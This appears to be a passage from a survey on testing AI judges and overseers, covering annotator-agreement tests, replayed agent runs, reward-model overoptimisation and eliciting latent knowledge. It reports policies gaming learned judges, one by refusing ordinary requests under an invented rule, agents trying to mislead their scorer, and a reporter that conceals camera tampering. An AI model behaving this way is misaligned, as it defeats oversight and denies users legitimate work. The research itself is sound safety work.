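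The counts also help explain very low scores. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a preprint on coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.85 on one measure to −0.02 on another. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the scores below zero largely to how rare some violations were, and notes that raw agreement was high. This is only partly reassuring, because kappa is negative only when the judge and the annotators flag fewer items in common than they would by chance. With very rare violations, that usually means they flagged no items in common.

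### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer still has to decide what score is good enough. Essay-scoring organisations may set a minimum kappa, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can stand in for a human evaluator. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

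1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with Anna.
3. Let $\rho^f$ be the fraction of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and $\rho^h$ the fraction on which Anna matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from Anna's figure, because the model is cheaper. The model beats Anna if $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$ and the difference is statistically significant.
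5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model matches the others better than Anna does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, $\rho^f$ has to exceed 0.70, and it clearly does ($p \approx 0.01$ before the correction). With 0.1, it has to exceed 0.80, and the margin is too small to be statistically significant ($p \approx 0.35$).

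So the model can "beat" Anna even if she does better on more items than it does. The larger allowance for experts makes sense when the aim is to save their time, but less so for safety work, where developers hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them, including by the consequences of mistakes, and suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high. Whoever runs the test should choose the allowance beforehand, because it can largely determine the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05.

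They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to a judge's usual work, in which experts compare conversations with language models. Results also varied within datasets. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

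The basic test has a serious weakness when most items are fine. In one dataset, experts gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would tie with them on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. This stops such a model from passing, but it doesn't add evidence about the rare items. If only two of 100 items are harmful, their formula gives an effective sample size of about eight. A developer testing a safety evaluator should add more harmful cases to the test set as well as weighting them.

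Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so reports of a passing result should always include how much the annotators agreed with one another. If only one expert is available, a variant of the test checks whether the model matches that expert better than non-experts do.

### Panels without shared annotators

In many projects each person labels only a few items, so there's no fixed group from which to leave someone out. This was true of 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, used to try out a newer test. Their preprint replaces one label per item instead of one annotator:

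1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human labels for each item. Together these form the all-human panel.
3. Replace one label per item with the model's to form the mixed panel.
4. Calculate the agreement within each panel, $R_h$ for the humans and $R_m$ for the mixed panel, using Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Repeat the procedure several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

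$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h.$$

This is a non-inferiority test, which means the model passes if it is no worse than a person by more than a stated amount. The allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the people's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to about 0.56, but if it is 0.90, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89.

On a set of summary ratings, agreement among the human panel was 0.60. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised it to 0.65, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54. No model passed the test on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and adding even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

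Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. The dataset mattered more than the choice of model or prompt, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people. With 200 items, it accepted 98%. It accepted less accurate models less than 5% of the time. On real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. On an image dataset with known right answers, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

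In the simulations, the new test also accepted more good models than the 2025 test when both wrongly accepted bad ones at the same rate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror worked on both tests, so they had no obvious reason to make the older one look bad.

The test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the allowance grows with disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Modgil's three annotators fell far below that, with an alpha of 0.047 for when to interrupt a coding agent.

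A model can also pass on the whole pool but fail for some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels drew on the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed in the Latinx group.

The mixed panel still has two people judging every item, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a developer replaces all three people with the model. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and there may be nobody left to disagree.

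### Shared mistakes and rare harms

Both tests use the judgments people share as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the best strategy in their test is to predict the majority vote. If only one of three reviewers notices a subtle security hole, a model that also notices it loses credit. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people.

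A hundred items also provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 actions has only a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

Suppose a developer instead collects $n$ independent harmful cases, and the model catches them all. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ for which that chance is 5%:

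$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on 100 harmful cases shows only that the model's miss rate is probably below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one. The cases have to be independent, and several attempts at one task usually aren't. They also have to resemble the harms the model will meet in use, and adding more cases can't guarantee that for kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

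False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the model catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a million actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the model catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the model flags 9,999 of them.
- Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about one in 100.

Catching the last harmful action would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be correct, the model could flag only about one in 10,000 safe actions. The false-alarm rate is easier to test than the miss rate because safe actions are plentiful. By the same $3/n$ rule, showing that the rate is this low would take about 30,000 safe actions without a false alarm.

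Even the model whose alarms are mostly false could save a lot of work, as long as people keep checking them carefully. If each check takes a minute, a person would need about 168 hours to review the alarms and nearly 16,700 hours to review every action.

### Planting flaws and replaying runs

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to search about 30 million actions to collect 3,000 natural harmful ones. Planted flaws are much easier to get, and they also let the developer test the human evaluators. In the 2022 experiment with deliberately flawed summaries, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help from critiques, so a model that only matched them would miss many too.

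For an intervention model, finding the mistake isn't enough, because the intervention also has to help. A normal log can't show this. The preprint *ReplayRCA* addresses this with a simulated online shop in which software can restore any earlier moment exactly. Agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and a program checks whether the final records are right. The test works like this:

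1. Restore a recorded run to the moment just before a chosen step.
2. Replace the agent's action with the one the evaluator proposes, and let the same agent continue by itself. Do this five times.
3. Restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times. This is the placebo.
4. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the new action.

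The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes recover without help. When the software restarted failed runs at a random step with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, these successes could be wrongly attributed to the evaluator.

In one run, an agent issued a series of refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an inadequate email. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo, for a score of +80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five in the placebo, for a score of −60. A test that gave credit for coming within one step of the right place would not have shown this difference.

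The 13 models first diagnosed 62 failed runs after the runs had ended, knowing that each had failed. Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, +51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five runs that no model repaired. Scoring the models by their agreement with each other would have produced a different ranking. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice of step more often than any other model did, but it ranked eighth when scored on whether the agent succeeded.

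Five models then supervised the same 62 failing runs step by step, mixed with 25 runs that were going to succeed. They could intervene once per run, before an irreversible action, and didn't know how the run would end. The table shows the gains in success rate on the failing runs, in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs, of 62 | False alarms, of 25 | Gain from live intervention | Gain from diagnosis afterwards |
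|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 | 45.2 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol each intervened in every failing run and raised three false alarms, so they would have tied if the test had counted only whether they stepped in during the right runs. But DeepSeek's interventions increased the success rate by 43.5 points, while Sol's increased it by 30.6.

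Sol was also much better at explaining failures afterwards than at preventing them. Its gap of 14.5 points was the only significant one among the four models tested in both roles. Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. A developer who chose an overseer because it explained past failures well could therefore end up with one that is poor at preventing them.

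These results come from a small test. With a five-point penalty for each intervention, only three of the ten differences between supervisors were significant after correction. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than most overseers would see, so the test is weak evidence of how many false alarms a person would get in normal use. One agent produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures, so a supervisor could have taken a shortcut by recognising that agent's style and leaving it alone. But in an extra check, supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of that agent's successes and 8% of the other agents', the opposite of what the shortcut would produce.

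The agents in *ReplayRCA* made mistakes but weren't trying to deceive their supervisors. The final check covers only what its designers thought to include, so an overseer would get no credit for stopping a leak of customer data if the leak would have left the refunds and stock records correct. Replay also requires an environment that software can restore exactly, which is possible for a test database but not for an email that has reached a real customer.

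The supervisors were general models following a prompt, and the experiment compared them with one another, not with people. The same method could test a model trained on recordings of human supervision. Developers could record people supervising agents in a restorable environment, then replay both the people's interventions and the model's. This would show whether the model prevents as many failures as the people it learned from, even when it intervenes at different moments.

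## How trained evaluators fail in use

An evaluator can do well in a careful test and fail a few months later. The test set stays the same, but in use the evaluator is applied to new tasks and new agents, and some of those agents learn from its verdicts. An evaluator can also have a fault from the start that no comparison with human labels would reveal.

### New tasks and stronger agents

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge goes out of date, using weak and strong models as stand-ins for older and newer systems. The weak models answered 17% to 26% of hard mathematics problems correctly, and the strong models 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The judge had to pick the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for a judge with 24 billion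 parameters on problems it hadn't seen.

| Judge | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on weak answers lost six points on answers from stronger models. The untrained judge lost nearly three, so stronger models' mistakes are probably harder for any judge to spot, and the outdated training data explains only part of the drop. The trained judge still did far better than the untrained one.

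Judges' scores fell more on new problems than on answers from new models. The judge trained on strong answers scored 81.3% when the problems came from its training data and only the answers were new, ten points higher than on new problems. On a test of mostly factual knowledge, a similar judge's score fell only one point when it moved to judging stronger models. The labels in all these tests came from answer keys, so the results show how a judge's scores change with new problems and models when its training labels are reliable, which human labels often aren't.

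Retraining on strong answers recovered the loss. Continuing to train the old judge on them takes less compute, but the published scores suggest that it helps less. In one comparison, continued training raised the old judge's accuracy on strong answers from 65.4% to 66.1%, while a judge trained on them from scratch reached 69.7%.

Two evaluators with nearly the same score on familiar cases can also differ widely on unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) compares models that check translations from ordinary language into formal logic. On familiar material, a model that scores the finished translation had an AUROC of 0.762, and a model that scores each step had 0.756. On six unfamiliar styles of logic problem, the finished-translation model fell to between 0.509 and 0.577, close to guessing. The step-scoring model ranged from 0.559 to 0.797, so on some styles it did at least as well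 as on familiar material.

Evaluators that are prompted but not trained can have the same problem, because developers choose the prompt using a small set of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge prompt that matched people's labels on 80% of 15 code directories but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories. Luck can explain much of this gap. A prompt that would agree with people 60% of the time in the long run has a 9% chance of matching at least 12 of 15 labels. If a developer tries ten such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about 60%.

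Evaluators may keep meeting unfamiliar cases in failed work, since an agent can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model trained to verify coding agents' trajectories. The model passed almost everything before training, and afterwards it was 78% accurate but still recognised only 64% of the failed runs. The paper suggests that failures are more varied than successes and their signs more subtle.

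None of these losses shows up in the evaluator's own scores, so people have to keep labelling a random sample of current cases, grouped by the agent that produced them. A developer needs about 430 new labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 71% to 65%.

### Training against a learned evaluator

Changes in an agent are more dangerous when the evaluator's scores cause them. If a developer rewards the agent for high scores, training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the evaluator scores highly by mistake. The program that found a fatal corner in Road Runner is an early example.

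*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller evaluators on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each evaluator while tracking the gold model's score, which they treated as the truth.

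They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

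where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the evaluator's size and its training data. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, while the small evaluator's score keeps climbing past both points.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the formula can be written in terms of the number of samples, $n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true quality peaks when the evaluator chooses among about 147 answers. If it chooses among 60,000, a third of the improvement disappears, even though the evaluator gives the chosen answer a higher score.

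Random error in the evaluator can't explain the fall. If its score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then an answer that scores $x$ above average is on average

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

better in truth. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. That would be disappointing, but higher scores would still mean better answers. For quality to fall, the evaluator's errors must be worse among the extreme answers that optimisation finds.

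Larger evaluators and more labels raised the peak, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. The KL penalty described earlier did no better than stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate evaluator. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem.

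How much optimisation can a given number of labels support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer for a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, of which a share $p$ bears on any given request, and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain is at most

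$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Going from 100 relevant comparisons to 10,000 raises this limit from about $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$. A developer who pays for 100 times as many labels can therefore expect only a little over a third more improvement, and should let the model move only about twice as far in KL divergence. A curve of this shape also closely fitted the experimental results, although the experiments again used a large model in place of people.

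Experiments with language models as judges raise a similar concern. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a prompted judge accepted their answers. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but no answer key. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy (the model being trained) before and after 150 training steps.

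| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded the same policy using the answer key, its accuracy hardly changed, so the weakest judges' rewards caused the collapse. The strongest judge did best but still accepted plausible but wrong solutions from a larger policy. In one, the policy worked through a problem correctly, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. All these models are small, and nobody had trained the judges for the task.

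In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Policies trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them, while gpt-oss-120b rated the same policies lower and lower. Larger judges delayed the decline, but a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

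The judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem, since scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b still scored such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a standard benchmark.

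A second, stronger judge can share the first one's weakness, and a developer who checked only the scores would have reported a success. Checking the judges' agreement on stored answers wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The largest immediate judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smaller of the two reasoning judges did (0.88 versus 0.86), yet the policies trained against them failed in very different ways.

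Agents may also deliberately study their evaluator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents in a test at OpenAI that tried to learn how their scorer worked and to mislead it.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs and having people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. A program that checks part of the work should also be able to override the judge's score. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of code that lacks a required function. The program scores it zero, but a judge with a weight of 0.5 scores it 0.4, so the broken code receives 0.2 and training may reinforce it. Setting the judge's score to zero whenever the program's check fails prevents this, but only for faults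 the program can detect.

### Learning what a person would believe

Having people read the answers works only if they can tell what is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine what happens when they can't. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. The system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.
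2. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it.
3. To predict that video, the model must in some form represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a "reporter", which reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
4. People can label only the simple cases reliably. The developers train on those and hope that the reporter will answer honestly in the complicated ones.

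Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the model has computed into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every simple case, so the training loss can't distinguish them. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it's still there.

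Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse if a model can predict them from the video. Suppose people make such mistakes in 1% of the training cases. A translator that gives the true answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of about 0.056, while a simulator that also predicts the mistakes can get close to zero, so training favours the simulator. Random slips don't have this effect because neither reporter can predict them, but trusting a convincing video is a predictable mistake.

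The argument applies to evaluators trained on recorded judgements, because behavioural cloning trains a model to predict what the person would decide. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility that training would produce the simulator was enough to rule this one out. They don't claim that it definitely would. They also assume, for simplicity, that the model and the person both reason with a tidy network of probabilities, which real systems don't.

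Attempts to rule out the simulator have run into further counterexamples. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or vary more with the model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary but still contain only what the person could have guessed. Where simulating a person is simpler than translating the internal state, this method is also simpler than translating.

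Experiments can test a milder version of the problem by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model, the student, on those labels. If the weak model is right 70% of the time, a student that simulated it perfectly would also score 70%. A student that scores higher must not have copied some of its teacher's mistakes. According to *DC-W2S* (2026), which applies the idea to biological reasoning, earlier work has shown that strong students can outperform their weak teachers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the hope that the strong model already represents the task well and the weak labels only have to bring this out. An early method from Burns and colleagues (2023) adds a term to the loss that increases the student's confidence in its own predictions.

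These results suggest that a model trained on flawed judgements need not reproduce the flaws, but it can't be relied on to avoid them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the cases changed between training and use, the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors. The paper's method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar cases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, a model trained on biased weak labels won't converge on the truth no matter how many labels it gets.

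These experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is, because they use a small model's errors where the vault involves a person's. Language models have read an enormous amount of human writing, including people's mistakes, so a person's errors may be much easier for them to predict.

A developer can look for a human simulator by testing the evaluator on cases where people reliably go wrong but somebody knows the truth, such as a planted bug that most reviewers miss. If the evaluator gets these cases right without training on similar ones, it isn't merely predicting people. If it makes the same mistakes as they do, more human labels of the same kind won't help. Labels from planted flaws or automatic checks might help, because they record what happened rather than what someone believed. No such labels exist for the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues most, in which nobody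 finds out what happened.

### Shortcuts in the record

An evaluator may also learn to rely on something that accompanied the human's decision but didn't cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

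An overseer can learn to rely on the person's previous decision as a shortcut. Suppose a log contains 1,000 steps and the person takes control once, for 20 steps in a row. The rule "do whatever the person did last time" is wrong only twice, when the takeover begins and when it ends. It is 99.8% accurate but would never start an intervention. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread in systems that imitate sequences of actions. It helps to leave earlier decisions out of the input, and to score the overseer only on the steps where an intervention begins.

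Evaluators that learn from comparisons have the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models trained on people's preferences to assign scores learned the wrong causes, even with many comparisons. Adding examples doesn't help if they all share the same coincidence, such as a bowl next to the cup.

When an evaluator relies on a shortcut, the model it trains can learn to exploit it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately". Many of those answers were truthful, which suggests that the model had learned a style that scored well regardless of content. The evaluators that overrated long essays similarly rewarded form over content.

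A developer has to change the cases deliberately to find a shortcut, for example by removing an agent's confident closing message, leaving the rest of the run alone and checking whether the verdict changes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) introduced an early remedy that used the same principle during training. The imitator learned many policies at once, each relying on different parts of its input, and then tried them out to find which parts mattered. The paper reported the problem in realistic settings but tested the remedy only in simpler artificial ones.

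Recording more about the human can also help identify what their decision depended on. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator looked to steer the imitator towards the parts of the image that mattered. For a code reviewer, a log of the files they opened might serve the same purpose. Such records are weaker evidence than they seem, because people also look at things that don't affect their decisions.

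### People who defer to the model

Developers often keep a person in the process to catch the evaluator's mistakes, but people tend to accept advice from automated systems without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to people turning their attention elsewhere when a machine seems to be handling a task, especially under a heavy workload. A reviewer with a long queue of cases and a usually reliable model works under these conditions.

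This explanation is consistent with the controlled fact-checking experiments described earlier, in which people who saw a wrong verdict did worse than unaided reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) adds evidence from data labelling. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

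The tasks were subjective, so a changed label wasn't always worse. The more serious problem was that grading the model against the assisted labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some labels, compared with grading it against the labels of people who had worked alone.

Suppose people working alone would agree with an evaluator on 80% of cases, and seeing its suggestions persuades them in half of the others. Measured agreement rises to 90%, although the evaluator has not changed. If the developer then trains a new evaluator on these labels, the new one learns some of the old one's mistakes as if they were human judgements, and the next test will count those mistakes as correct.

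People who label test cases should decide before they see the model's verdict. This rule is worth following on a random share of everyday cases too, and the log should show which labels came from people who had already seen a suggestion. A developer can also add deliberate mistakes to the review queue. If the reviewers catch few of them, their approval of the remaining cases is weak evidence that the evaluator got those right.

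## Deciding how much oversight to hand over

In selective automation, a developer lets a model decide some cases and leaves the rest to people, usually by setting two thresholds. Suppose a judge scores each agent run by estimating the probability that the agent completed its task. Runs that score below 0.05 automatically count as failures, runs above 0.98 automatically count as successes, and a person reads the rest.

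The lower threshold can throw away good work, and the upper one can let bad work through. If $s$ is the score, and $y$ is 1 for a run that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, the two error rates are

$$\text{wrong rejections} = \Pr(y=1 \mid s \le \theta_{\text{reject}}), \qquad \text{wrong releases} = \Pr(y=0 \mid s \ge \theta_{\text{release}}).$$

Each rate is a share of the automatic decisions on that side, not of all runs. Coverage is the share of all runs that the model decides. Moving the thresholds further apart usually reduces errors, but it lowers coverage and leaves people more runs to read.

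### Knowing when to abstain

Ought wanted its imitator to abstain whenever it couldn't predict what the person would do. This works only if people can handle the remaining cases. Ought's trees grow exponentially, so even automating 90% of the steps could leave too many for people. A queue of agent runs is easier to handle because it grows only in proportion to the number of runs, and halving the queue halves the work.

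Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project tested whether a model could make well-calibrated predictions of judgements that take people time and research. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Some questions called for a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. People gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes to reach a final, slow judgement. For other questions, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, and had up to eight minutes and a search engine.

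The algorithms had to predict the slow judgements. Always guessing 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on the estimates and 0.137 on the political statements. The best algorithm reduced these to 0.098 and 0.123. It used other judgements of the same question and ignored both the wording and the person answering, so it would not have helped with a question that nobody had answered.

Evans and colleagues put much of the blame on their dataset. Extra time changed people's answers less than they had hoped, and they couldn't separate most differences in skill from noise. Current language models can make far better use of a question's wording, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. Still, people who were confident after a quick look were less likely to change their minds, so a developer could have people glance at every case and save the long review for those that leave them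 unsure, though this would fail on work that is wrong but looks right.

### A certificate for automatic decisions

Gan and colleagues asked how much agent evaluation their trained judge could take over without exceeding a fixed error budget. They answer with a certificate, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the runs that this judge rejects automatically were successes". They look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that budget.

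They tried this on seven collections of runs. The judge in each case is the four-billion-parameter model described earlier. It was trained to copy verdicts and then, for most of the collections, trained further with reinforcement learning. The table uses a 10% budget.

| Kind of run | Test runs | Tasks | Equivalent independent runs | Runs certified for automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in customer service | 1,280 | 84 | 257 | 29.7% |
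| Realistic websites, expert labels | 200 | 68 | 91 | 58.5% |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 39 | 83.6% |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 38 | 75.8% |
| Terminal commands | 520 | 13 | 30 | 36.9% (too few tasks) |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 459 | 0% |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 21 | 61.9% (too few tasks) |

The number of equivalent independent runs is often much smaller than the number of test runs, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with the design effect,

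$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. The terminal collection has 40 attempts at each of 13 tasks, with a correlation of 0.43, which gives a design effect of almost 18. Its 520 runs therefore carry about as much information as 30 unrelated ones.

A standard certificate treats runs as independent, which can make its guarantee too strong. On the simple web tasks with weak agents, such a certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases with a 20% error budget. Gan and colleagues then drew new random samples of tasks from the same data, and the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of those samples, although the certificate had guaranteed at most 5%. The evidence against the standard certificate is fairly narrow, however, because the failure was clear on only one collection and the guarantee held in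 all their simulations, including some they had designed to break it.

Their own certificate, TaskBoot, resamples whole tasks:

1. Choose 40 candidate thresholds before testing any of them.
2. Draw tasks at random from the calibration data, with repeats allowed, and keep all the attempts at each task that comes up.
3. For each threshold, calculate the share of rejected runs that had succeeded.
4. Repeat this many times. Accept a threshold only if the error stays within the budget in at least 99.875% of the samples.
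5. Use the accepted threshold that rejects the most runs, and check it on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

The requirement is strict because testing 40 thresholds gives 40 chances for one to pass by luck. Each threshold therefore gets only a fortieth of the 5% allowance. In the check on new tasks, about 3% of the web runs and about 1% of the tool-use runs that the judge rejected had succeeded, both well within the 10% budget.

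Most of the judge's improvement came from imitation. On tool use, certified coverage rose from zero before training to 29.3% after imitating verdicts, and reinforcement learning then added only 0.4 points. On the realistic websites, where the verdicts came from human experts, coverage was already 51.0% before training. Imitation raised it to 56.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.5%. The smaller gains could be due to chance.

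### How far to trust the certificate

TaskBoot's guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of tasks grows. In simulations where the true error was known, the guarantee failed in no more than 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. This is good evidence that the guarantee is reliable for tasks like the simulated ones.

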